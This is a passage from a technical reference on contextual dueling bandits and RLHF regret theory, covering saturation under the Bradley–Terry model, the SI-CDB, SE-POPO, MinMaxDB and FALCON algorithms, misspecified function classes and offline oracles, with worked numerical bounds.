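So the total squared error is on average at most twice the oracle's log-loss regret. For a finite class, exponential weights can keep the log-loss regret to $\log|F|$, which bounds the average total squared error by $2\log|F|$, the same bound as for square loss. Saha and Krishnamurthy also remark that their method doesn't depend on using square loss.

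The two losses differ when a preference is nearly certain. Suppose the oracle predicts a 99.9% chance of winning when the truth is 99%. The excess log loss is 0.014, about 87 times the excess from predicting 50.9% when the truth is 50%. The excess square loss is the same in both cases. Log loss is therefore better suited to estimating large reward gaps, although no estimator can make up for a lack of information in the data.

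### Saturation and the inverse-slope factor

Under the BTL model, the link function flattens as the reward gap grows:

| Reward gap | Chance that the better action wins | Inverse slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

If one action's reward is 8 higher than another's, it loses about one duel in 3,000. With a gap of 10, it loses about one in 22,000. A learner would need thousands of duels to tell these cases apart, and almost all of them would have the same result. In this state, called saturation, the preference is so nearly certain that a duel's outcome gives little information about the size of the reward gap.

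Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factors in earlier RLHF theory to this effect. The usual proof first bounds regret by the errors in the predicted rewards. It then has to relate those errors to what the learner observes, using

$$\text{error in reward}\;\approx\;\frac{\text{error in probability}}{\sigma'(\text{reward gap})},$$

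where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. A proof that must cover every possible duel uses the smallest slope, so it multiplies the errors by $\kappa$. If rewards lie in $[-B,B]$, gaps can be as large as $2B$, and

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{\sigma'(2B)}=2+e^{2B}+e^{-2B}.$$

This is about 9.5 for $B=1$ and 22,000 for $B=5$.

So a guarantee can depend on $\kappa$ through the oracle, as with second-order GLMtron, or through converting preference errors into reward errors. Either way, many existing bounds multiply $\sqrt T$ by a power of $\kappa$. With $\kappa=22{,}000$, a regret bound of $\kappa\sqrt T$ averages more than one unit of reward per round until $T$ reaches about 480 million.

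Gaps this large are realistic in RLHF. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question with a single correct answer, where nearly every judge prefers a correct response to an incorrect one. Under the BTL model, such a strong preference requires a large difference in reward.

### SI-CDB: choosing an informative opponent

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, propose an algorithm that removes $\kappa$ from the main term of the regret bound. They assume the BTL model, a finite set of actions, and a class of reward functions with values in $[-B,B]$ that contains the true one, $r^\star$. In each round, their algorithm, SI-CDB, does the following:

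1. It finds $r_1$, the reward function with the smallest total log loss on past duels.
2. It picks the first action greedily, so $a$ is the action with the highest reward under $r_1$.
3. It forms a confidence set of all the reward functions in the class whose log loss is within $\beta_t$ of the loss of $r_1$. The threshold $\beta_t$ is of order $B$ times the logarithm of the size of the class. (For infinite classes, a covering number replaces the size.)
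4. It picks the second action $b$ together with a reward function $r$ from the confidence set, so as to maximise
$$2r(x,b)-r_1(x,b)-2r(x,a).$$
5. It plays $a$ against $b$ and adds the result to its data.

The objective in step 4 is easier to read after some rearrangement. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the choice, it equals

$$r_1(x,b)+2\Bigl(\bigl[r_1(x,a)-r_1(x,b)\bigr]-\bigl[r(x,a)-r(x,b)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

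The first part favours an opponent with a high estimated reward. The second part favours an opponent that might be better than estimated. It is twice the amount by which a plausible reward function could shrink or reverse the estimated gap between $a$ and $b$.

Suppose the fitted rewards of three actions are 3, 2.5 and −4, so the first action is the greedy choice. Suppose also that the confidence set allows the gap to the second action to be 1 smaller than estimated and the gap to the third to be 3 smaller. The scores are 3 for playing the first action against itself, $2.5+2=4.5$ for the second action and $-4+6=2$ for the third, so SI-CDB picks the second. The gap to the third action is more uncertain, but only because that comparison is saturated, and even the plausible reward function most favourable to the third action puts it 4 below the first.

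In general, SI-CDB tests a challenger only if its estimated gap could be wrong by at least half. When no challenger meets that condition, the algorithm plays its top-ranked action against itself.

#### Why both errors concern the duel that took place

Zhang and colleagues measure regret as the total shortfall of both actions, $R=2r^\star(a^\star)-r^\star(a)-r^\star(b)$, which is twice the reward regret defined earlier. Below, $\Delta_r=r(a)-r(b)$ is the difference between the two actions' rewards under a reward function $r$, and $r_2$ is the reward function from step 4.

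With high probability the confidence set contains $r^\star$. The learner could therefore have picked $a^\star$ and $r^\star$ in step 4, and its actual choice must score at least as high:

$$2r^\star(a^\star)-r_1(a^\star)-2r^\star(a)\;\le\;2r_2(b)-r_1(b)-2r_2(a).$$

Substituting this into $R$ leaves one term that involves the unknown best action, $r_1(a^\star)$. Since $a$ is greedy under $r_1$, that term is at most $r_1(a)$, and so

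$$R\;\le\;|\Delta_{r_1}-\Delta_{r^\star}|+2\,|\Delta_{r^\star}-\Delta_{r_2}|.$$

Both terms on the right are errors in the reward gap of the pair that duelled. If both errors are at most $u$, the regret is at most $3u$. The true gap between the two actions can't exceed their combined shortfall, so it is also at most $3u$, and the estimated gaps are at most $4u$. For $u=1/4$, all these gaps are at most 1, so the sigmoid is still steep there, with slope at least $\sigma'(1)\approx0.197$, however large $B$ is.

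This argument depends on both actions having low regret. If only the first action counted toward regret, the learner could play the best action against a terrible one, incur no regret, and learn almost nothing from the result. Zhang and colleagues conclude that controlling the regret of both actions is useful even to someone who cares only about the first.

#### The localized eluder dimension

It remains to show that the errors can't stay large for long. The eluder dimension of a function class measures how many times a learner can fit all the earlier inputs and still make a large error on a new one. Roughly, it is the length of the longest sequence of inputs such that, for each input, some two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but differ noticeably on that one.

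The ordinary eluder dimension can be very large for saturated models, because it counts disagreements between functions that are far from the truth. Zhang and colleagues use a localized version, introduced by Bakhtiari and colleagues, that measures disagreement with the truth by expected excess log loss. A new duel counts as a surprise at scale $\omega$ if some reward function has a total excess loss of at most $\omega$ on the previous duels but more than $\omega$ on the new one. The localized dimension is the length of the longest sequence of surprises for any $\omega$ in a chosen range. Capping that range leaves out surprises at larger scales.

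The proof divides the rounds according to whether both errors are at most $u$. In rounds with small errors, the sigmoid is steep, so a small excess loss implies a small regret. In the other rounds the proof has to use the worst-case slope, but the dimension limits how many there can be, and each one adds at most $4B$. Write $D_u$ and $D'_u$ for the localized dimension at the two relevant scales. The theorem states that, with high probability and for every $u>0$,

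$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{18\,\Gamma_u\,T}{\sigma'(4u)}}\;+\;4B\,N_u,\qquad N_u=2+D'_u\Bigl(1+\frac{8\kappa\beta_T}{u^2}\Bigr),$$

where $\Gamma_u$ is of order $\beta_T\log(1+BT)\,D_u+B$. The first term covers the rounds with small errors, and the second covers the rest. The algorithm doesn't use $u$, so it needn't know which value gives the lowest bound.

If rewards are linear in $d$ features, the bound becomes, up to logarithmic factors,

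$$d\sqrt{BT}+d^2B^2\kappa^2.$$

According to Zhang and colleagues, the first term has the best possible dependence on $d$ and $T$. It also improves on the leading term of $dB^{3/2}\sqrt T$ in earlier work on linear rewards by Di and colleagues. That term already avoided $\kappa$, but their method does not extend to general classes.

The second term depends on $T$ only through logarithms but is exponential in $B$, so SI-CDB's guarantee is insensitive to saturation only in the limit of very long runs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term is about 9,000 with $d=10$ and $B=1$, and the first term overtakes it after about 800,000 rounds. With $B=5$, the second term is about $1.2\times10^{12}$. Regret can't exceed $4B=20$ per round, so the bound is uninformative for the first 60 billion rounds.

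#### Computation

SI-CDB only partly reduces to regression. Step 1 is an ordinary regression problem, but step 4 searches over actions and reward functions together, subject to a constraint on the total loss. An oracle that only makes predictions can't do this. For linear rewards, replacing the confidence set with an ellipsoid reduces step 4 to adding an uncertainty bonus to each action's estimated reward. For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues suggest alternating between gradient steps on the reward function and a search over actions, but their guarantee assumes that the algorithm solves each problem exactly.

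### A conversion without the exponential factor

Zhang and colleagues say that, before their work, it was an open problem to remove the exponential factor from the leading term for general reward classes. According to Chen and colleagues, Xie and colleagues had conjectured that RLHF might be unable to avoid the factor. However, MinMaxDB's 2021 theorem seems enough to remove it when the number of actions is moderate. The argument below is this reference's own calculation, not a published theorem.

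Under the BTL model, the margin by which the best action beats an action with reward gap $g$ is

$$2\sigma(g)-1=\tanh(g/2).$$

This function is concave for $g\ge0$, so between 0 and $2B$ its graph lies above the straight line that joins its endpoints:

$$\tanh(g/2)\;\ge\;\frac{\tanh(B)}{2B}\,g,\qquad\text{or}\qquad g\;\le\;\frac{2B}{\tanh(B)}\,\tanh(g/2).$$

Best-response regret and reward regret share a benchmark here, the best action, so applying the inequality to each of the learner's two choices gives

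$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward regret}]\;\le\;\frac{2B}{\tanh(B)}\;\text{BR-Regret}_T .$$

The conversion factor grows linearly with $B$:

| $B$ | $\kappa$ | $2B/\tanh(B)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 57 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 485 million | 20 |

The usual proof divides by the slope of the sigmoid at its flattest point. This calculation uses the average slope from zero to the largest gap, which is much greater. This works because the learner can avoid a bad action without estimating exactly how far it falls short of the best one. If the learner estimates a gap of 7 when the true gap is 10, its estimate of the reward is wrong by 3, but its estimate of the margin is wrong by less than 0.002, and it should avoid the action in either case. Small gaps do matter to the choice of action, but the sigmoid is steep there.

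The oracle doesn't bring $\kappa$ back if the class is finite. Each reward function $r$ corresponds to a margin function $\tanh\bigl([r(x,a)-r(x,b)]/2\bigr)$, so the class of margin functions is no larger than the class of reward functions and also contains the truth. Exponential weights then has $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)\le2\log|F|$ for every value of $B$, and MinMaxDB satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward regret}]\;\le\;\frac{2B}{\tanh(B)}\sqrt{10\,KT\log|F|}.$$

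For ten actions, a million rounds, a million reward functions and $B=5$, the bound is about 370,000, or 0.37 per round, when the worst action can be 10 below the best. If the conversion factor were $\kappa$, the bound would exceed 800 per round and be useless.

The conversion itself is implicit in earlier work. A lemma of Chen and colleagues compares the best response $y^\star$ with another response $y$ by pitting both against a third response $y'$. Let $R_{\max}$ be the width of the reward range, which is $2B$ here. If the reward of $y$ is at most 1 above that of $y'$, then

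$$r^\star(y^\star)-r^\star(y)\;\le\;20R_{\max}\bigl[\Pr(y^\star\text{ beats }y')-\Pr(y\text{ beats }y')\bigr].$$

If $y'=y$, the second probability is 1/2, so the reward gap is at most $10R_{\max}$ times the margin by which $y^\star$ beats $y$. This is the same conversion with a factor of $20B$ instead of about $2B$. Chen and colleagues use the lemma to analyse a different algorithm.

#### What replaces the exponential factor

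The cost of using MinMaxDB in this way is a factor of $\sqrt K$. SI-CDB's leading term has the localized eluder dimension where MinMaxDB's bound has $K$, and it grows with $\sqrt B$ instead of $B$. For a finite class, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in $T$ and $B$, the two bounds are

$$B\sqrt{K\,T\log|F|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{B\,D\,T\log|F|},$$

where $D$ is the dimension. SI-CDB's leading term is therefore smaller when $D$ is below about $BK$.

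Which algorithm has the better regret bound depends on the problem. Suppose there are 100 unrelated contexts with ten actions each. The learner has to learn nine reward differences per context, so $D$ is about 900. With $B=5$, $BK$ is 50, and MinMaxDB has the better bound. If rewards are instead linear in 20 features and there are 1,000 actions, $D$ is roughly 20 and $BK$ is 5,000, so SI-CDB's leading term is about 16 times smaller than MinMaxDB's. But SI-CDB's additive term grows exponentially with $B$ and would still dominate in runs of any realistic length.

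For language models, $K$ would be the number of possible responses, so $\sqrt K$ would be astronomically large. The eluder dimension is known to be small for linear and generalised linear functions and some kernel classes, but not for neural networks in general. Even a single ReLU neuron must have an eluder dimension exponential in its number of inputs, since a smaller one would let an optimistic learner beat the $2^d$ lower bound described earlier.

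Exponential weights is also computationally impractical for large classes, so the calculation shows mainly that the data contain enough information to avoid $\kappa$. For linear rewards, plain GLMtron is efficient and its guarantee doesn't involve the slope, but it raises the dependence on $T$ to $T^{3/4}$. The second-order version restores the $\sqrt T$ dependence but reintroduces $\kappa$. By the argument from Pinsker's inequality, an efficient log-loss oracle whose regret is logarithmic in $T$ and free of $\kappa$ would give $\sqrt T$ dependence without $\kappa$.

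### The reward range in RLHF

Chen and colleagues address the case where the set of responses is too large for a regret bound with a factor of $\sqrt K$ to be useful. In their setting, the context is a prompt, the actions are responses, and the learner is a language model trained on new comparisons as they arrive. Their goal is a final model whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

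A common way of collecting comparisons is to draw one response from the current model and the other from the original reference model. As training proceeds, the current model's response wins almost every time, even if it is far from the best available. The learner then stops getting useful information about how to improve.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, updates the opponent in stages:

1. It begins with the reference model as the opponent, which it calls the sampler.
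2. It runs a subroutine, POPO, for $T$ rounds. In each round, the current model's response duels a response from the fixed sampler, and the learner updates the model.
3. The output of POPO becomes the new sampler, and the process repeats for about $R_{\max}$ stages.

POPO minimises regret in preferences, which is the difference between the best model's chance of beating the sampler and the current model's. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. POPO adds a bonus to the DPO objective for models that would often beat the sampler, whereas earlier methods added a bonus for high estimated reward.

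A weak sampler is still useful at first. If the best response beats the sampler's response nearly every time, then POPO will find a response that also beats it nearly every time. That response may be much worse than the best one, but its reward exceeds the sampler's by at least a constant. Repeating this about $R_{\max}$ times brings the sampler close to the best model. The condition in the lemma then holds, and preference regret converts into reward regret with a factor proportional to $R_{\max}$.

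The resulting theorem states that SE-POPO needs, up to logarithmic factors, about

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, where $\mathcal R$ is the class of reward functions. It assumes that every preference probability is a linear function of $d$ known features of the prompt and the two responses. Together with the BTL model, this is a restrictive assumption, though Chen and colleagues extend the result to other classes with a more general complexity measure.

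With $R_{\max}=10$, the factor $R_{\max}^7$ is ten million. An algorithm whose regret is proportional to $e^{R_{\max}}$ needs a number of comparisons proportional to $e^{2R_{\max}}$, or about 485 million, so the improvement at this range is about fiftyfold if the constants are similar. MinMaxDB's average reward regret falls below $\varepsilon$ after about $10K R_{\max}^2\log|F|/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. This bound grows much more slowly with the reward range, which is useful when there are only a few candidate responses. However, it is also proportional to the number of responses, $K$, which makes it meaningless for free-form text, while SE-POPO's bound doesn't depend on $K$.

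Another difference is that SI-CDB's bound covers the regret of both actions throughout training, whereas SE-POPO's theorem concerns the reward of the final model. While SE-POPO trains, especially early on, one of the two responses comes from a weak sampler, so their total regret could be large. That is acceptable when paid annotators compare the responses, but less so when the comparisons come from users who wanted a good answer.

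An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports their account of saturation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with iterative DPO, using a reward model as the judge. In one version, both responses came from the current model, and in the other, one came from the original model. After three rounds, the win rates against the original model were similar, at 91.2% and 89.4%. Chen and colleagues report that the difference in average reward was much larger, and that the version that used the original model as opponent barely improved between the second and third rounds. The win rates reflect little of this difference because win rates against a weak opponent are themselves saturated.

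The evidence that SE-POPO itself is better is weaker. On held-out prompts, its win rate was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an earlier exploration method by Xie and colleagues, and 72.4% for iterative DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark that corrects for response length, the three methods scored 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1% respectively. The tested version of SE-POPO also drops part of the bonus, because computing it would require slow sampling from the model during training. The preference-regret bound provably still holds after this change, up to a term that is small when the model is only weakly penalised for departing from the reference model.

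## When the function class is wrong

MinMaxDB's guarantee assumes that the class $F$ contains the true average preferences $f^\star$. The class of all functions would always satisfy this, so the assumption is restrictive only because $F$ must also be small enough for the oracle to learn.

If the function class does not contain the true preference function, best-response regret can grow linearly with the number of rounds. Suppose that every context is new and that, in each one, a coin flip has decided in advance which of two actions always wins. Past duels don't help the learner predict the next winner, so it picks the loser half the time on average. An opponent who knows the winner beats it by an average of 1/2 per round, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

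Policy regret, which compares the learner with a fixed set of policies $\Pi$, can still be small. Suppose $\Pi$ contains a million policies, chosen before the coin flips, and each picks the winner about half the time. If the learner plays at random, even the luckiest policy finishes only about 260 ahead of it on average. Saha and Krishnamurthy note that without realizability, a learner can always achieve sublinear policy regret but cannot always achieve sublinear best-response regret. However, low policy regret is useful only if $\Pi$ contains a good policy, and in this example every policy picks the winner only about half the time.

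### The 2015 algorithms

Results that do not assume realizability are called agnostic. For duels, the main ones are still those of Dudík and colleagues.

Their first algorithm, described earlier, runs two copies of Exp4.P against each other. It is slow because Exp4.P keeps a weight for every policy. In each round, every policy picks an action, and each copy draws an action with probability roughly proportional to the total weight of the policies that picked it. The copy then divides the observed reward by that probability, to correct for how rarely it tries some actions, and uses the result to adjust the weights of the policies that picked the drawn action.

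Exp4.P guarantees, even against an adversary, that no policy's total reward would have exceeded the copy's by more than $12\sqrt{KT\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}$. The two copies' rewards cancel, as in the earlier calculation for sparring, so the policy regret is at most this same expression plus a smaller term for noise in the verdicts, which is the optimal rate.

The other two algorithms, SparringFPL and ProjectedGD, avoid the list of policies by exploring first:

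1. For $m$ rounds, the learner duels pairs drawn uniformly at random.
2. For each duel, it forms an estimated preference matrix with $K^2o_t$ in the entry for the pair that duelled and zeros elsewhere. Each pair has probability $1/K^2$, so the estimate is correct on average.
3. These matrices estimate how any policy would fare against any other. With high probability, all the estimates are accurate to order $K\sqrt{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/m}$.
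4. The learner computes an approximate von Neumann winner over policies and draws both actions from it in every remaining round.

Step 4 involves a game with $|\Pi|$ rows and columns, but only the policies' choices in the $m$ exploration contexts matter, so a much smaller matrix describes it. SparringFPL solves the game by simulating two players. At each step, each player adds random noise to its past losses and uses a classification oracle to find the policy that would have done best. It outputs an equal mixture of the policies one player used. ProjectedGD instead improves one player's strategy with gradient steps, while the oracle finds the other's best reply.

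Balancing the cost of exploring against the remaining error gives regret of order

$$K^{2/3}T^{2/3}\bigl(\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)\bigr)^{1/3}.$$

With ten actions, a million rounds, a million policies and $\delta=0.01$, this bound is about 120,000, compared with 14,000 for $\sqrt{KT\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}$, ignoring constants in both. These algorithms are efficient only in that the computation they need is polynomial. In the same example, the bound on SparringFPL's oracle calls is about 80 billion, again ignoring constants. However, Dudík and colleagues note that a fixed exploration phase suits many large companies, whose systems often can't update the exploration strategy as data arrive.

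#### Why the oracles are not comparable

The classification oracle finds the policy in $\Pi$ with the lowest total loss on a given dataset. This task is well defined however the data arose, so it doesn't require realizability. The online regression oracle's guarantee also holds for any data, but the oracle's predictions are close to the truth only if $F$ contains a function that is close to the truth.

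Neither oracle gives an obvious way to build the other. A method that finds the decision tree with the lowest loss doesn't predict winning margins, and a method that predicts margins well in sequence may not be able to search a set of policies. The theorems also use different benchmarks. Saha and Krishnamurthy add that methods based on square loss have tended to work better in experiments with ordinary contextual bandits.

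### A barrier for the standard proof

For ordinary bandits with independent contexts and rewards, Agarwal and colleagues achieved the optimal rate in 2014 with a classification oracle and no realizability. Their proof shows that the learner can estimate the regret of every policy. If $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)$ is the true regret per round and $\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}_t(\pi)$ is the estimate after $t$ rounds, then

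$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)\le2\,\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}_t(\pi)+\frac{c_0}{\sqrt t}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}_t(\pi)\le2\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)+\frac{c_0}{\sqrt t},$$

where $c_0$ grows at most logarithmically with $t$. Saha and Krishnamurthy's Proposition 4 shows that a dueling learner can't have this guarantee without regret of order $T/c_0^2$. Here, the regret of a policy is the largest average margin by which another policy beats it.

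Their example has no context and three actions, each of which is also a policy:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | −1 | 0 | $\varepsilon$ |
| $c$ | 0 | $-\varepsilon$ | 0 |

Action $a$ always beats $b$ and ties with $c$. Nothing beats $a$, so playing it against itself has no regret. Action $c$ has regret $\varepsilon$, but only because $b$ beats it by that margin. The learner can measure $\varepsilon$ only by dueling $b$ against $c$, because the probabilities in the other duels don't depend on $\varepsilon$. Any duel that includes $b$ has regret of at least 1/2, because $a$ always beats $b$ and never loses to the other action.

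Now consider two versions of the problem, one with $\varepsilon=c_0/\sqrt T$ and the other with $\varepsilon=8c_0/\sqrt T$. After $T$ rounds, the guarantee implies that the estimated regret of $c$ is at most $3c_0/\sqrt T$ in the first version and at least $3.5c_0/\sqrt T$ in the second, so the learner can tell from its estimate which version it is in. Only duels between $b$ and $c$ provide evidence about this, and each is like tossing a coin with one of two slightly different biases. Telling the biases apart takes on the order of $1/(7c_0/\sqrt T)^2=T/(49c_0^2)$ tosses. With $c_0=1$, that is about 20,000 high-regret duels in a million rounds and 2 million in 100 million rounds.

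A rougher estimate requires fewer high-regret duels. For accuracy $s$, the learner needs about $1/s^2$ of them and may then lose up to $s$ per round by following a policy it has misjudged. The total, $1/s^2+sT$, is smallest when $s$ is about $T^{-1/3}$, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, the same dependence on $T$ as the efficient 2015 algorithms.

The proposition rules out a step in a proof but does not rule out an efficient algorithm. In the example, the learner can do well without knowing the regret of $c$, because it can play $a$. Sparring Exp4.P has regret of order $\sqrt T$ here, so the duels provide enough information. By contrast, the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound that Saha and colleagues prove for Borda regret applies to every algorithm. Saha and Krishnamurthy call their result a somewhat weak form of hardness, but conclude that an efficient agnostic algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt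 T$ probably needs new techniques.

#### Progress since then

One possible approach is sparring, which runs two copies of an adversarial bandit algorithm against each other, with an algorithm that needs only a classification oracle. For years, the regret bounds for such algorithms were too weak. *Improved Regret Bounds for Oracle-Based Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues, 2016) gave regret of order $(KT)^{2/3}(\log|\Pi|)^{1/3}$, and the dependence on $T$ did not improve until Banihashem and Hajiaghayi reduced it to $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

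Their algorithm keeps a running score for each policy, represented implicitly by past data. To choose an action, it draws extra contexts from the same distribution as the real ones, adds random noise to each policy's score based on the actions the policy chooses in those contexts, and follows the policy that then scores best. It tunes the size of the noise separately for each context and action. It forces only $1/(K(T+1))$ exploration on each action per round, and the proof doesn't require an accurate estimate of every policy's regret. Proposition 4 is therefore no obstacle to this approach.

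The theorem still doesn't cover sparring, because it assumes an adversary fixes all losses before play begins, whereas a sparring partner reacts to earlier duels. The proof bounds regret one round at a time, conditional on the past, so an extension looks plausible if the learner only has to match each fixed policy on average, rather than the best policy in hindsight. The extension has not been proved, and the method would also need a supply of extra contexts.

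### Classes that are only slightly wrong

In practice, $F$ is more likely to be slightly wrong than useless. Foster and Rakhlin prove that SquareCB then degrades gradually. If some function in $F$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true average for every context and action, regret is at most

$$2\sqrt{KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)}+5\varepsilon\sqrt K\,T .$$

The second term grows linearly with $T$, so a longer run doesn't remove it. This growth isn't a flaw specific to SquareCB. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) cites a lower bound by Lattimore and colleagues which shows that linear bandit algorithms with $d$ features also can't avoid regret of about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per round.

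Both results are for single-action bandits. A version for duels follows quickly from MinMaxDB's one-round inequality, which holds for any true matrix, whether or not it belongs to $F$. (The calculation is this reference's own.) Only the oracle's guarantee changes. If $f$ is the function in $F$ within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, then

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat y-o)^2-(f-o)^2\bigr]=(\hat y-f^\star)^2-(f-f^\star)^2 ,$$

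so the total expected squared error is at most $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)+\varepsilon^2T$. Putting this into the earlier bound and choosing the best $\gamma$ gives

$$\text{BR-Regret}_T\le\sqrt{5KT\bigl(\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)+\varepsilon^2T\bigr)}\le\sqrt{5KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)}+\varepsilon\sqrt{5K}\,T .$$

The best $\gamma$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and levels off at $\sqrt{20K}/\varepsilon$ as $T$ grows, instead of increasing forever, so the learner never stops exploring. The table gives the bound per round for ten actions and a class of a million functions. The last two columns both have $\varepsilon=0.01$, but in the last one the learner sets $\gamma$ as if the class were correct.

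| Rounds | Correct class | $\gamma$ adjusted for $\varepsilon$ | $\gamma$ not adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 million | 0.037 | 0.080 | 0.10 |
| 100 million | 0.0037 | 0.071 | 0.68 |

A small error in the function class hardly matters in a short run, but in a long run a learner that relies too heavily on its predictions loses almost all of its regret guarantee.

Unfortunately, the learner doesn't usually know $\varepsilon$. Foster, Gentile and colleagues solve this for single actions by running about $\log T$ copies of their algorithm, each tuned to a different error level. For a million rounds, that is 13 copies. A master bandit algorithm chooses which copy to follow in each round, using the losses that the copies receive. The combined regret is of order

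$$\sqrt{KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}(T)\log T}+\varepsilon_T\sqrt K\,T$$

when the $K$ actions are unrelated. Here $\varepsilon_T$ is a root-mean-square error over the contexts that occurred, which can be much smaller than the worst error over all contexts. The method doesn't transfer directly to duels, since the verdict of a copy's own duel doesn't measure how good its two actions are. The master would have to compare copies by making them duel each other.

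The effect of an error also depends on how much better the best action is than the next best. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) finds a threshold for linear reward models with $d$ features at about $\Delta/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in expected reward between the best action and the next best. Errors below the threshold do no lasting harm, but larger ones can prevent efficient learning. With 20 features and a gap of 0.1, the threshold is about 0.02. Large errors on a few actions are more dangerous. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) proves that any algorithm with optimal regret for perfectly linear rewards must have linear regret on some problems where only a few actions depart from the linear model.

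### Drifting preferences

Preferences that change over time also violate realizability, since no single function fits the whole run. This is easier to handle if each round's preferences still match some function in $F$. Saha and Krishnamurthy remark that MinMaxDB's theorem still applies if the oracle can track the changes, which some online regression methods can do when the drift is slow enough.

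Sudden changes are manageable too, if they are rare. Suppose that the truth switches between functions in $F$ at most ten times in a million rounds. Exponential weights can treat every possible sequence of functions with ten switches as a single function. For a class of a million functions, the logarithm of the number of sequences is at most

$$11\ln(10^6)+10\ln(10^6)\approx290 .$$

This raises the bound on the oracle's regret from 27.6 to 580, and MinMaxDB's regret bound from 0.037 to 0.17 per round. The computation would be impractical, but the example shows that occasional changes raise the regret bound by only a limited amount.

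### Signs of a wrong class

Foster, Gentile and colleagues observe that a learner doesn't seem able to estimate the misspecification level without knowing the true averages. A high square loss proves nothing, because even perfect predictions have a high loss when duels are close. But several checks can reveal a problem:

- **Calibration.** Among duels with a predicted margin of about 0.4, the average verdict should also be about 0.4. With 10,000 independent duels, the standard error is at most 0.01, so a difference of 0.05 would be strong evidence of a bad fit.
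- **A richer class.** If a larger model has an average square loss that is lower by 0.01 on new duels, the smaller model's root-mean-square error is at least 0.1. The reverse doesn't hold, since both models could be wrong in the same way.
- **Cycles.** If $F$ assumes hidden rewards, then reliable evidence that $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$ in the same context shows that it is wrong.
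- **Losing to a fixed policy.** A learner close to a von Neumann winner shouldn't keep losing to any policy. Occasional duels against a simple baseline test this directly.

A model trained on too little data can fail the first, second and fourth checks even if its class is correct, so failures that persist as data accumulate are stronger evidence that the class is wrong. Drift in preferences can also cause failures. To distinguish drift from a wrong class, the designer can refit the model on recent duels only. If the class is adequate and preferences have drifted, the refitted model should pass.

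Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, propose single-action algorithms that return to a safe policy when there is evidence that misspecification is increasing regret. A dueling learner could do the same if the baseline check showed it starting to lose, although the paper's regret guarantee doesn't cover that case.

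## Using offline oracles and handling large action sets

MinMaxDB's guarantee assumes an online oracle. Good online oracles exist for small finite classes and linear models, but are much harder to find for neural networks, which most people would want to use today.

The proof for online gradient descent requires a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, and a neural network's loss isn't. Exponential weights doesn't require convexity, but it keeps a weight for every function, and a network with just 1,000 on-off parameters can represent up to $2^{1000}$ functions. Ordinary training doesn't fit the online protocol either, because it requires a fixed batch of data that engineers can shuffle and go through several times, stopping when the error on held-out examples stops falling.

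An offline oracle needs only that batch. The theory still has a gap, because nobody can prove in general that training finds a network with nearly the lowest loss. But an engineer can compare candidate models on held-out duels before deploying one.

In exchange, offline oracles require the contexts to be independent draws from one distribution. If the training batch contains only weekday queries and the learner then faces only weekend queries, a model that fits the batch perfectly can still predict badly. An online oracle would also make mistakes at first, but it would learn from them, and its regret bound already includes them.

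For regression with rewards, *Taming the Monster Every Context* allows the context distribution to change between rounds, as long as its density stays within a factor of $A$ of a fixed base distribution. The regret bound then grows by a factor of $A^{3/2}$, which is about 2.8 for $A=2$ and 32 for $A=10$, so the result is useful only for mild shifts.

### FALCON: one fit per epoch

With rewards, giving up the online oracle doesn't worsen the rate of regret. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, reach the optimal rate, $\sqrt{KT\log|F|}$ for a finite class, with about $\log T$ calls to an offline oracle. Their algorithm, FALCON, works as follows:

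1. It divides the rounds into epochs, each as long as all the earlier ones together.
2. At the start of an epoch, it fits one reward model to the data from the previous epoch.
3. It applies inverse-gap weighting to that model's predictions in every round of the epoch.
4. It raises $\gamma$ for the next epoch, in proportion to the square root of the size of the new training batch.

FALCON discards older data because the offline guarantee requires independent examples from a single distribution. Examples from the same epoch meet this requirement because the model and $\gamma$ are fixed, which fixes the learner's action probabilities in each context.

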